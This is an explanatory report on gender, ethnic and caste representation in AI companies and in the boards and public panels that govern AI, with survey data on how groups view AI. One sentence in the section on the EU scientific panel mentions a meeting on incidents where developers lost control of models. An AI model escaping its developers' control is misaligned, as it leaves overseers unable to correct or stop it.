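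Google's figures for the Asia-Pacific region suggest that visas are not the main cause of Asian people's lower share of leadership jobs. Asian people there are 92.4% of technical staff, 87% of non-technical staff and 75% of leaders, while white people are 25.3% of leaders and less than a tenth of all staff. Most of the Asian staff presumably work in or near their own country and do not need a US visa. Google may send managers from its American headquarters, or fill many regional posts from Australia. Either practice would favour people who already know the senior managers in California, and American-born engineers at headquarters are also more likely to know them than foreign-born ones.

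The remaining explanation is bias in promotion, for instance if managers see Asian engineers as technically strong but not as leaders. The figures fit this explanation, but they would look the same if fewer Asian engineers wanted to manage people. Distinguishing the two would require data on who sought promotion and how managers rated them, which companies do not publish. Two Indian-born chief executives, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, are often cited as counterexamples but are weak evidence about the many directors and vice-presidents below them. A single "Asian" category would also hide differences between groups, for example if Indian-born staff advanced easily and Chinese-born staff did not.

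### Women of colour

Women's share of Google's US technical jobs rose from 17.5% in 2014 to 26.7% in 2023. Asian women accounted for 7.8 of those 9.2 points, rising from 8.5% to 16.3%. White women's share rose only from 8.7% to 9% and Black women's from 0.4% to 1.2%, while Hispanic women reached 1.3%. A company could therefore report steady progress for women while the shares of its technical jobs held by white, Black and Hispanic women barely grew.

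Women make up about 32% of Google's Asian technical staff and 21% of its white technical staff. So a company's figure for "women in AI" depends partly on how many of its engineers are Asian.

Asian women outnumber white women among Google's US staff, 16.1% to 14.6%, but white women outnumber Asian women among its leaders, 18.9% to 10.6%. Relative to their share of staff, white women are about as well represented in leadership as white men, and better represented than Asian men. Black women are 2.4% of both staff and leaders but 1.2% of technical workers, so their scarcity at Google begins with entry to technical jobs rather than with promotion, although percentages this small can shift when a few people join or leave. The LinkedIn study that found women in 13% of top AI jobs has no ethnic breakdown, so it can't be used to tell whether the same pattern holds for AI executives.

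### Degrees, hiring and departures among Black and Hispanic staff

Black and Hispanic students each earn roughly a tenth of US bachelor's degrees in computer science, close to their shares of technical jobs in the census data. This suggests that most of their underrepresentation in ordinary computing work arises before graduation. Some of it arises at school. Context reports that about 60% of public high schools offer computer science, and that Black, Hispanic and Native American pupils are less likely to have access to it.

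The pool of Black and Hispanic Americans with computing degrees is much smaller at the doctoral level. Together they receive a few percent of US computing doctorates, while students on temporary visas receive more than half. Research jobs at AI labs often go to people with doctorates, so one would expect Black and Hispanic people to make up a smaller share of researchers there than of software workers generally, even if the labs hired without bias.

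Degrees alone do not determine whom a company hires. The Black share of Google's technical hires in the United States rose from 3.8% to 6.4% between its 2020 and 2021 reports, too short a time for the supply of graduates to have changed much. HR Grapevine reports that the Black share of hires across all of Google's US jobs rose from 5.5% in 2019 to 9.4% in 2021, and Google's own table shows that it fell to 7.2% the next year. The increases suggest that recruiters had been overlooking qualified people, or that Google was winning them from other employers. In the second case, the industry's figures would not have improved.

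Representation also depends on who leaves. According to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Is Struggling to Retain Women, Minority Employees* (2024), Black workers made up 10% of Microsoft's US departures in the year to June 2024 but 6.6% of its US staff, so they left about one and a half times as often as their share of staff would predict. Hispanic workers were 9.8% of departures and 8% of staff. These counts include layoffs as well as resignations, and people hired in the recent wave of recruitment may have had the least protection when Microsoft cut jobs. Despite the headline, women left roughly in proportion to their numbers, making up 32.7% of departures worldwide and, according to HR Brew, 32.8% of the workforce.

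In Google's 2023 report, Black employees were slightly over-represented among all leavers but slightly under-represented among those leaving technical jobs. Growth in the Black share of Google's US staff has nevertheless slowed. According to HR Grapevine, the share was 5.7% in the 2024 report, up from 5.6% a year earlier.

### Outside the United States

Google's report is also one of the few sources on ethnicity by rank in other regions. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, white people are 75.1% of Google's staff and 83.5% of its leaders, while Asian people are 13.6% of staff and 7.7% of leaders. Black people are about 4% of both. Google doesn't collect ethnicity data where local law forbids it, so the regional totals leave out some countries.

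In much of the world, statistics record nationality rather than ethnicity. Nationality measures reasonably well how far a country depends on foreign engineers, but it fails as a measure of ethnic representation. An engineer born in London to Indian parents counts as British, and an immigrant who becomes a citizen may no longer count as foreign.

A worldwide category like "Asian" reveals little in India, where it covers almost every employee. Caste, an inherited social rank, is the more relevant division. Indian law reserves places for disadvantaged castes in government jobs and in public universities, including the Indian Institutes of Technology, which train many AI engineers. Private employers have no such obligation. Large listed companies must report how many women they employ but not the caste of their staff, so outsiders cannot track graduates who held reserved places into the technology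 industry. The next census, due in 2027, is meant to record everyone's caste.

Indian engineers can also carry caste distinctions abroad. In 2020 California's civil rights agency sued the networking company Cisco, alleging that two managers of Indian origin had discriminated against an engineer from a caste once called "untouchable". Cisco denied the allegation, and in 2023 the agency dropped its case against the two managers. US reporting rules put all three men in the same group, so diversity reports would not show such discrimination.

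France publishes nothing comparable, because its law tightly restricts the collection of ethnic data. China's census records 56 official ethnic groups, but its AI companies do not report how many of their staff belong to each. Because about nine in ten people are Han, such figures would be of little use for understanding who advances. Data on whether someone grew up with rural or urban household registration, which affects access to schools and universities, would probably be more useful. Britain asks about ethnicity in its census and labor surveys, so estimates are possible for IT staff as a whole.

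## Who sits on the boards and public bodies that govern AI?

Women hold nearly half the seats on the United Nations' expert panel on AI, but only 15% of the board seats at California's best-funded private AI companies. The more balanced bodies are mostly advisory and choose members under rules that call for balance. The people who can give orders to a company or a government agency are mostly men. Ethnicity is harder to describe because the official lists that include members' origins give only a country.

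### What company boards decide

A company's board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves budgets and large deals, and can tell management to delay a product. It rarely reviews the design of a particular model. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, although he returned within days.

The broadest count of AI company boards, published in October 2025, covered 140 of the best-funded private AI companies headquartered in California. Women made up 15% of the directors, and more than 40% of the boards had no women. The office of Jennifer Siebel Newsom, who is married to California's governor, produced the count with the company database Crunchbase and Illumyn Impact, a group formerly called Him for Her (Hinchliffe, 2025).

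The high share of all-male boards mostly follows from the low share of women directors. Private companies have small boards, which can easily have no women when few directors are women. Women were 9% of directors at companies that had raised between $50 million and $99 million, and 62% of those boards were all male. At companies that had raised more than $100 million, women were 19% of directors and 32% of boards were all male. If every board had five seats and companies filled them at random from pools with 9% and 19% women, 62% and 35% of boards would be all male. The results therefore suggest that women are scarce across the whole group, rather than kept out by a separate set of companies.

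Hinchliffe interprets the difference between the two funding levels as a sign that women's share of board seats rises as start-ups grow, because larger start-ups add directors with commercial and operational experience. This is plausible. For example, if an all-male board of two founders and three investors adds two independent directors, one of them a woman, women's share rises from zero to 14%. But the report compared different companies at one point in time, so the better-funded ones may have had more women on their boards from the start.

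Founders and investors hold most board seats at private companies, and women are a minority of both. Hinchliffe notes that boards also tend to fill the remaining seats from their own networks. A company could therefore hire its engineers and managers fairly for years without its board changing much.

It is unclear whether AI companies have fewer women directors than comparable companies in other industries. Women hold about 30% of board seats in corporate America, a share that has stalled after its first fall in more than a decade (Rogelberg, 2026, *If you take your foot off the pedal at all*). That is twice the 15% at California's AI companies, but private companies generally have fewer women directors than listed ones. A 2020 Him for Her study of heavily funded private companies across all US industries found that women held 11% of seats and that 49% of boards were all male. Women's share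 had been rising quickly, from 7% a year earlier, so it was probably well above 11% by 2025. Most of the gap between 15% and 30% may therefore come from private ownership rather than AI itself.

### The boards of the leading developers

The companies that build the most widely used models have more women directors than the California average. Directors change often, so each count in the table has its own date.

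| Company | Date of count | Directors | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2026, before its stock-market listing | 7 | 2 |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | 8 | 2 |
| Alphabet (Google) | June 2025 | 10 | 2 |
| Meta | May 2025 | 15 | 4 |
| Microsoft | December 2024 | 12 | 5 |

Of the 52 directors on these boards, 15 (29%) were women. That is about the same share as at large US companies, and more than twice women's 13% share of C-suite AI leaders in LinkedIn's study. Boards can recruit from finance, medicine, law and government, where more women have held senior posts, while a chief scientist almost always comes from research. Few of the women on these boards have built AI systems themselves.

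Board seats carry more power at some companies than at others. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control slightly more than half at Alphabet. Directors there can advise and object, but they can't outvote the founders in a dispute over who runs the company. The share of women on Meta's board is therefore a poor guide to who decides what Meta does with AI.

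Stockholders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose members have no financial stake in the company, elect Anthropic's board. According to Anthropic, directors chosen by the Trust became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, a pharmaceutical executive, joined in 2026. The Trust also picks its own new members, so a handful of trustees have a large say over both bodies. Its chair is Neil Buddy Shah, and the trustees whose appointments Anthropic has announced include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. All three are men, and a count of Anthropic's directors alone would leave them out.

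Since 2024, OpenAI's board committee on safety and security has had the authority to delay the release of a model. When the committee became independent, one of its four members was a woman, Nicole Seligman. Few governance roles affect a particular AI system so directly, and on a committee this small, replacing one member can change the share of women by 25 percentage points.

### Public bodies and their balance rules

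Governments and international organisations list the members of their expert bodies, which makes counting easier than at private companies. The United Nations' *FAQ* on its panel gives a gender count. The European Commission publishes the names and nationalities of its scientific panel's members but no gender count, so the figure below relies mainly on first names. The US figures come from the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) and, for the task force, Riley's *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (2026).

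| Body | Date | Members | Women | Rule on balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | February 2026 | 40 | 19 (48%) | Gender and geography |
| EU AI Act scientific panel | November 2026 | 60 | About 25 (42%) | Gender and nationality |
| US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | March 2026 | 15, with co-chairs | 2 (13%) | None on gender or ethnicity |
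| White House AI task force | October 2026 | 7 named officials | 0 | None on gender or ethnicity |

The UN panel reviews research on the risks and benefits of non-military AI and reports once a year to a forum open to all member states. It can't set rules or prescribe policy. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The UN Secretary-General proposed 40 of them based on expertise, gender, geography and a mix of disciplines, and the General Assembly appointed them until February 2029, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. No more than two members may have the same nationality.

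The gender criterion probably made a difference. A random draw of 40 people from a field with 30% women would include 19 or more women only about 1.5% of the time. But the selectors did not draw only from computer science, and the panel also has experts in children's rights, philosophy and journalism. The members elected a man and a woman as co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

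The panel is also geographically broad. Of the 40 people listed in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, 15 come from Europe, the United States or Canada, 12 from Asia and the Middle East, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and one from Australia. But nationality and workplace often differ. Four of the eight African members are professors in Luxembourg, Switzerland, Canada and the United States. They may know their home countries very well. Tegawendé Bissyandé, for example, co-founded an AI center in Burkina Faso. Still, a panel whose African members all worked in Africa would probably have different contacts and research priorities.

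The EU's panel is more closely tied to enforcement. Its 60 experts advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can also issue "qualified alerts" about systemic risks. The office can then demand information from a developer, and the Commission can fine developers that break the rules. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

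The panel's gender rule is weaker than its nationality rule. The Commission gave preference to the under-represented gender only when candidates were equally qualified. But the panel must have one to three experts from each EU country and the associated states of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, and together these experts must make up at least 80% of its members. Only seven of the 60 members are citizens of countries outside Europe. One is Egyptian, one is Chinese, and the others are from the United States, Canada and Australia. The panel is mostly European, as one would expect of a body that enforces European law, but companies build and sell the models it examines all over the world. Its chair and vice-chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës, are both men.

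Yoshua Bengio sits on both panels. Balance rules can spread seats across countries and genders without spreading influence as widely, because organisers keep turning to a few famous experts.

Aside from gender balance, these bodies differ in their ties to the technology industry. The European Commission's call for experts required candidates for the EU panel to be independent of any AI provider. The UN panel includes employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, who must disclose their interests. The main US advisory council consists largely of people who run technology companies.

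### The American bodies

President Trump's first 13 appointees to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) include Mark Zuckerberg, Sergey Brin and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The two women are Safra Catz of Oracle and Lisa Su of the chip company AMD. David Sacks and Michael Kratsios co-chair the council. Scientific American reported that all but one of the 13 are leading technology executives and at least nine are billionaires. Including the co-chairs, two of the 15 members are women, which matches women's share of top AI jobs, as one would expect of a council drawn mostly from technology executives. The members' shared occupation and wealth may matter as much as their gender.

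The order that created this version of PCAST criticises "ideological dogmas" that "elevate group identity above individual achievement", according to MeriTalk. US law requires federal advisory committees to have a balance of viewpoints, but not of genders or ethnic groups, so gender and ethnic balance depends on the president. Joe Biden's version had 30 members in 2021, and half were women.

The order caps the council at 24 members, so the president can still add more. Under the White House's *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), PCAST can also set up subcommittees and technical advisory groups, so outsiders could contribute without having a seat. But these groups report to the council, which decides what reaches the president.

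In October 2026 Trump also created an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after the name the administration now uses for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Riley also lists Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. These seven officials are all men.

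Condoleezza Rice, the first Black woman to serve as secretary of state, and Sacks both advise the task force from outside government, though *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) counts Sacks as a member. Including both would make it one woman out of nine. The task force reports to the president and to the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, so one of the two people above it is a woman.

The task force has little formal power. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend how agencies should use their existing authority. But its members run many of those agencies, and their power comes from those jobs. Ferguson can open a case against a company for deceiving consumers, and Hegseth decides which AI systems the military buys. A gender rule for the task force would therefore change little unless the president also appointed more women to run agencies.

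After its first meeting, the task force asked PCAST to assess AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Several PCAST members will therefore advise on the control of products their own companies sell.

Trump has said that the task force will also consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Consultation can include people whom the membership leaves out, but it gives them no vote, and officials choose whom to hear and how to summarise their views.

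### Safety and security institutes

National AI safety or security institutes test advanced models, in most countries only when the developer agrees. At the end of 2024, women led three of the six best-known: Elizabeth Kelly in the United States, Akiko Murakami in Japan, and Lucilla Sioli at the EU's AI Office, which does similar work and also enforces the law. Men led the institutes in Britain, South Korea and Singapore. This was a much better balance than at the top of AI companies, but six posts are too few to establish a pattern. A single change, such as Kelly's departure in February 2025, can move the share of women by 17 points.

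These institutes are part of government or close to it, and several of their first heads came from the civil service, economic policy or applied industry. This may partly explain the difference from the companies, where founders and star researchers take most of the top jobs. The directors have influence mainly through what their staff find. Even without the legal power to stop a release, a director can publish a worrying result or warn a minister in private.

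### Staff in ethics, policy and compliance

Most people who work on AI governance do not sit on a board or panel. They write internal policies, review products before launch and keep the records that regulators ask for. Women are probably better represented among them than among engineers, though the evidence is indirect. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reported in 2025 that about half of AI governance staff belonged to ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. In US labor statistics, women are roughly half of compliance officers and two-fifths of lawyers but about a fifth of software developers.

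Those figures suggest that women make up roughly 35% of AI governance staff, assuming they are 45% of the half who work in such teams and 25% of the half who work in technical or mixed teams. This would be well above their 26% share of US hires into AI jobs in 2025, but still short of half. Changing the assumptions by a few points would not alter either comparison.

The same is not true of ethnicity. In *Are AI ethics conferences different and more diverse compared to traditional computer science conferences?*, Acuna and Liang (2021) found that white authors were more common at two AI ethics conferences, including FAccT, the leading one on fairness and accountability in computing, than at traditional computer science conferences. Black researchers had a similar share at both kinds of conference. Studies like this usually have to guess ethnicity from names, and these findings are five years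 old and may be out of date. The result is plausible, though, because Asian researchers are a large part of technical computer science, while AI ethics also draws on law, philosophy and social science, which in the United States have a larger share of white scholars.

Research on AI ethics also leans towards Western participants. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides, Tahaei and colleagues, 2023) examined 128 papers published from 2018 to 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. In 84% of the papers, all the participants came from Western countries, and in 63% they all came from the United States.

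AI ethics jobs in technology companies often carry responsibility without much authority. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues (2023) interviewed people who did this work. Interviewees struggled to get attention in organisations built around product launches, and to express ethical goals in the metrics managers used to judge success. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on. Raising concerns was personally risky, especially for staff from marginalised groups. Interviews can't establish how common these problems are, and people with grievances may be more willing to talk, but similar accounts from different companies suggest that the problems are not unusual.

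Women in AI governance jobs range from advisers whom a manager can ignore to officers whose approval a product needs, and a headcount of "AI ethics staff" combines the two. In 2023, for example, Microsoft laid off a team that had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, but it kept its Office of Responsible AI, which is headed by a woman, Natasha Crampton, and writes the rules that product teams must follow.

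New laws may strengthen the position of compliance officers. The EU's AI Act will require certain users of high-risk systems, such as public bodies, to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using such a system. A compliance officer who can point to a legal duty and a possible fine is harder to overrule than one who can only point to a company value. But the law does not guarantee that the officer will be senior, and an overworked team can reduce an assessment to form-filling.

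### Where the principles come from

Before governments passed laws on AI, companies, ministries and research groups published ethical principles for it. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 such documents in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*. American and British organisations wrote about 40% of them. African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. The search covered documents in English and a few other European languages, so it must have missed some texts in Chinese and other languages, but the imbalance is too large for language alone to explain.

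*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2023) reviewed a larger collection of 200 documents on AI principles and found a similar pattern, with about two-thirds coming from North America and Western Europe. Where the documents named their authors, about a third of the names were women's, which is only slightly more than women's share of AI researchers.

Documents published since 2019 have a wider range of authors. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and twenty countries in Latin America and the Caribbean signed a declaration on ethical AI in Santiago in 2023. The ASEAN group of South-East Asian countries published an AI guide in early 2024, and the African Union approved a continental AI strategy later that year.

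*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including those of the G7 and the OECD. Seven countries had joined all of these initiatives, while 118, most of them in the global South, had joined none. Partly in response to this uneven membership, the UN set up a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025. The Dialogue is open to every member state but can't make binding rules.

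Countries outside the main initiatives can pass their own laws, but most will be regulating imported systems, since the leading models come mainly from the United States and China. A regulator in Nairobi can ban a product or fine a local company that misuses one. It would have a much harder time changing how a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou trains its next model, unless the country's market is large enough for the developer to care about losing it.

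## Do women, men and ethnic groups want different things from AI?

American women are less optimistic about AI than American men, and the gap is widest among people who work on AI. Men and women differ less on what they want AI systems and their makers to do. Among ethnic groups, white Americans are the most worried and Asian Americans the most hopeful.

Even if men and women held the same views, an all-male leadership could lack knowledge that comes from experience. In the Pew Research Center study *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Black AI expert describes asking an image generator for a Black family at a table and getting pictures in which everyone looked biracial. A developer who knew few Black families might have seen nothing wrong with the pictures, whatever their views on AI policy.

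### Experts and the public

Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and weighted their answers to match the population. Between August and October it also surveyed 1,013 AI experts, drawn from a list of US residents who had published or spoken at any of 21 AI conferences. The conferences ranged from technical meetings to ones on business and ethics. About 12% of those listed responded.

These experts are mostly researchers rather than executives. Two-thirds worked at a college or university, 40% were students and only 21% worked for a company. Men made up 74% of them and women 21%. Half were Asian, 32% were white, 5% (about 50 people) were Hispanic and 2% (about 20) were Black. The Hispanic and Black groups were too small for Pew to report their views separately, so the surveys can't show whether Black and Hispanic people who work on AI see it differently from their colleagues.

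Pew asked both groups what effect AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years. Some respondents expected an even mix of good and bad effects or were unsure.

| Group | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Male AI experts | 63% | 12% |
| Female AI experts | 36% | 23% |
| Experts at companies | 63% | 10% |
| Experts at universities | 55% | 17% |
| Men, general public | 22% | 32% |
| Women, general public | 12% | 37% |
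| Asian adults, general public | 31% | 19% |
| Hispanic adults, general public | 19% | 30% |
| Black adults, general public | 15% | 28% |
| White adults, general public | 15% | 38% |

Women who work on AI are less optimistic about it than their male colleagues, but most are not pessimists. As many expect a positive effect as expect an even mix of positive and negative effects, and they are more optimistic than men in the general public. Other questions produced gaps of similar size, such as whether the experts thought they would one day trust AI to make important decisions for them (58% of men and 30% of women). Because the survey included only about 210 female experts, the 27-point gap in the table has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is far too small to account for the gap.

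The gender gap among the public is 10 points, and it could not have reached the experts' 27 because just 22% of men in the public were optimistic. Comparing odds, the number of optimists divided by the number of everyone else, is fairer. Male experts' odds of being optimistic are about three times those of female experts, while men's odds in the general public are about twice women's. The gap is therefore wider among experts on this measure too, but the difference between experts and the public is smaller than it is in percentage points.

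Part of the gap may also arise because women and men work in different parts of the field. Pew's list included conferences on AI ethics, where women are probably better represented and speakers spend more time on AI's harms. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If half of the female experts and a tenth of the male experts worked on ethics and similar subjects, and men and women in the same field had identical views, Pew's figures would imply that only about 2% of the people in ethics were optimists, compared with 70% of everyone else. Age does not help explain the gap, since experts of all ages were about equally optimistic.

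Experts and the public differ more than men and women do within either group. McClain and colleagues found that 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, and 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected a positive effect on how people do their jobs. More than half of the public was extremely or very concerned about job losses, compared with a quarter of experts.

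A more even gender balance among AI leaders would therefore bring their views only part of the way towards public opinion. Women hold 13% of top AI jobs in LinkedIn's study. If these leaders thought like Pew's experts of the same gender, about 59% would be optimists. Raising women's share to half would lower that to about 50%, still almost three times the public's figure.

Newer figures suggest that women's doubts don't come mainly from never having tried AI. In February 2026, 47% of women and 50% of men told Pew they had used a chatbot, according to *Pew finds women more skeptical of AI despite similar chatbot use* (2026). In 2024 the shares were 28% and 39%, although Pew has since changed the question. Yet only 11% of women and 22% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on society, almost the same shares as expected it to be good for the country in 2024. Familiarity may still play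 some part, because men were more likely to use chatbots daily and to say they had heard a lot about AI.

### Ethnic groups

In Pew's 2024 survey, 54% of white adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 47% of Black adults, 47% of Hispanic adults and 28% of Asian adults. The gap between white and Asian adults was almost three times the gap between women (55%) and men (46%). The results for Asian adults represent only those who speak English.

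Age probably explains part of this pattern. Concern rises from 39% among adults under 30 to 59% among those over 65, and white Americans are older on average than the other three groups. Asian Americans are also more likely to have a degree and to work in technology. Pew's figures do not separate the effects of age, education and occupation from those of ethnicity.

The figures count against the assumption that ethnic minorities are generally more wary of AI, so a company that hired more Black and Hispanic staff would have little reason to expect more doubts about AI. Differences do appear on questions about how a particular group is treated. For example, 46% of Black adults and 37% of white adults said that AI designers do not take Black people's views into account well.

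### Whose views people think AI reflects

Pew also asked how well the people who design AI take different groups' experiences and views into account. Three-quarters of experts thought designers did this at least somewhat well for men, and 44% thought so for women. The figures were 73% for white adults, 50% for Asian adults, 27% for Black adults and 25% for Hispanic adults. The public ranked the groups in the same order, although about four in ten were unsure. Among experts, 50% of men and 27% of women thought designers considered women's views well.

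Head counts do not fully explain these answers. Asian people are about half of Google's US technical staff, yet experts rated designers' attention to Asian people's views well below their attention to white people's views. Respondents may have been thinking of who leads the companies, or of whose words and pictures are in the training data. The answers are also impressions, so they are better evidence of whether people feel considered than of whether a product works for them.

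*Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies media and politics, also found in newer data that both men and women said AI development and AI-generated content reflect men's needs and perspectives better than women's. The study combined a survey of more than 5,000 US adults with web browsing records and an analysis of more than 78,000 US news articles about AI. Both men and women had low trust in AI, and women trusted it less. Women more often associated AI with worry and anxiety, and men with curiosity and excitement.

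In the survey, women were more likely than men to report never having used AI, but browsing records from desktop computers show no statistically significant difference in whether women and men had ever used it. Among those who had, men spent 4.6% of their browsing time on AI, compared with 2.9% for women. The survey may therefore overstate the gap in who has tried AI, but both sources show a difference in how heavily men and women use it.

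In the news articles, men were cited as experts 4.3 times as often as women and named in headlines 14.6 times as often, so women received about 19% of expert citations and 6% of headline mentions. Women make up almost 28% of US authors and inventors in AI, so journalists seem to cite them somewhat less than their share of researchers would predict. The headline figure probably depends more on who runs the largest companies, since a few famous chief executives get so much coverage.

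Industry ties may also favour men. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* examined which AI scholars appear in British and American news. Women were 6% of the scholars sampled and received 6.7% of the mentions. Scholars affiliated with industry were 16% of the sample but received 64.8% of the mentions. A director or minister who knows few women in AI is therefore unlikely to hear from many through the press.

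### What people want from AI

Most of these questions ask what people expect, and people who want the same thing from AI can disagree about whether they will get it. When Pew asked about rules and control, the large gap between experts and the public almost disappeared. In both groups, more than half worried that the government would regulate AI too little, and a minority worried that it would regulate too much. Similar shares of experts (57%) and the public (55%) wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Among experts, 67% of women and 54% of men wanted more control, a gap about half as large as the one between women and men over AI's effect on the country.

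Men and women who dislike AI also give similar reasons. *Women don't like AI. They have reasons* (Peck, 2026) reports on a September 2026 Morgan Stanley poll of 2,000 consumers. Among people with negative views, 57% of women and 54% of men said AI was developing too quickly without enough safeguards. Women were more likely to object to a data center near their home (44% to 36%), and men were more likely to be concerned about data privacy (49% to 39%).

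A 2025 survey of Californians found larger differences on some policies. *The Gender Trust Gap in AI* (George and Manalese, 2025), a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that 53% of men and 38% of women supported mandatory AI education in schools. Only 16% of men and 8% of women supported government use of AI in personal or community decisions. Women answered "don't know" more often on nearly all the questions about work and the economy, so their lower support there does not always mean more opposition.

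In Pew's 2025 report, 55% of women and 46% of men were more concerned than excited about AI, while 7% of women and 15% of men were more excited than concerned. George and Manalese write that a Pew study found women twice as likely as men to be concerned, instead of excited, about AI in daily life, but the two-to-one difference in the 2025 report is in excitement.

The most detailed comparison of values, *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022), surveyed 743 people chosen to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks such as labelling data) and 175 AI practitioners. Participants picked the five most important of 12 values. They then rated values in specific situations, such as a bank using AI to screen loan applicants, and said which should take priority when two conflicted. The study came out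 six months before ChatGPT, so none of the situations involves a chatbot.

The public sample chose safety most often, with 76% putting it in their top five, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often. When values conflicted, most people in all three samples put privacy above performance and safety above human autonomy. They disagreed most about whether fairness should come before performance.

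The practitioners surveyed by Jakesch and colleagues put fairness in their top five more often than the public sample did, even though fewer of them were women (40% against 52%) or Black (2.2% against 15%). Politics explained about a quarter of the difference in how the two groups viewed fairness, as 52% of practitioners called themselves liberal, against 26% of the public sample. Recruitment may also have mattered, because 156 of the 175 practitioners came through an open call on Twitter, which probably attracted people already interested in AI ethics.

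Practitioners also rated most of the values less important than the public did. Women and Black respondents gave higher ratings than others, but their underrepresentation among practitioners explained only about 15% of the difference. By that estimate, a workforce that matched the public in gender and ethnicity would still rate the values lower than the public does.

### Differences within groups

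In the ratings collected by Jakesch and colleagues, the gap between women and men was smaller than the spread of opinion within each group. After adjusting for politics, education, age and other factors, women rated most values about a fifth of a standard deviation higher than men. (The standard deviation measures how far individual ratings typically fall from the average.) If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would rate a value higher than a randomly chosen man with a similar background about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

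The kind of AI system affected ratings more than who gave them. People rated fairness and accountability about three-quarters of a standard deviation lower for an AI that recommends movies than for one that screens loan applicants. Practitioners' ratings were up to 0.4 standard deviations below the public's, about twice the usual gap between women and men. Education had no clear effect. People who had experienced discrimination did not rate fairness as more important than others did, but they were more likely to put it above privacy.

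Together, these factors explained between 7% and 15% of the variation in ratings, so people with the same gender, ethnicity, politics and job still disagreed a great deal. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise, because people do not answer a survey question exactly the same way each time.

Gender gaps in general attitudes to AI are larger than this, and similar in size to other well-known divisions. Morgan Stanley subtracted the share of people with a negative view from the share with a positive one and got +30 for men and -1 for women, a gap of 31 points. Peck reports gaps of 31 points between conservatives and liberals, about 39 points between people under and over 55, and 20 points between high and low earners. Subtracting the shares in this way roughly doubles the difference between groups. If everyone had been either positive or negative, Morgan Stanley's scores would mean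 that 65% of men and about 50% of women were positive.

Politics explains little of the gender gap in that poll. Liberals were less positive than conservatives, and American women are more liberal on average than men. But even if women were 15 points more likely than men to be liberal rather than conservative, that would account for only about 5 points of the 31-point gap. In California, George and Manalese found only small differences between Democrats and Republicans and much larger ones between women and men. The two surveys asked different questions a year apart, so comparing them is not a reliable way to tell whether AI has become a more partisan issue.

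### Group averages and individual views

Some people object that inferring a person's views from their gender or ethnicity is stereotyping, and for individuals the data support this objection. Based on Pew's figures, a company that appointed a female expert to get someone more doubtful about AI would get an optimist more than a third of the time. Asking candidates what they think would work better, and it would avoid treating one woman as speaking for all women or one Black engineer as speaking for all Black people.

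Average differences between men and women can affect the range of views in a group, even though they don't show what any particular member thinks. Among the experts Pew surveyed, 12% of men and 23% of women expected AI to be mostly bad for the country. A ten-person board chosen at random from the male experts would have a 28% chance of including nobody with that view. With five men and five women, the chance would fall to 14%.

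A group can also find it hard to notice that a view is missing. Jakesch and colleagues cite research on the "false consensus effect", in which people assume that the population shares their own group's opinion. Members of a uniform group have fewer chances to discover this error because nobody in the group disagrees. The same could apply to the people whose ratings developers use to train a model.

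The reply has a limit, because boards do not choose their members at random. A founder who wants enthusiastic directors can find enthusiastic women, and a mixed board chosen that way may have no wider a range of opinion than an all-male one. Selecting for expertise narrows opinion too. Because 35% of the general public expect AI to be bad for the country, ten people drawn at random from the public would include at least one with that view about 99% of the time. On this question, a company would therefore widen the range of views more by including people from outside the AI field than by balancing men and women within it.

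## Do mixed groups judge better than uniform ones?

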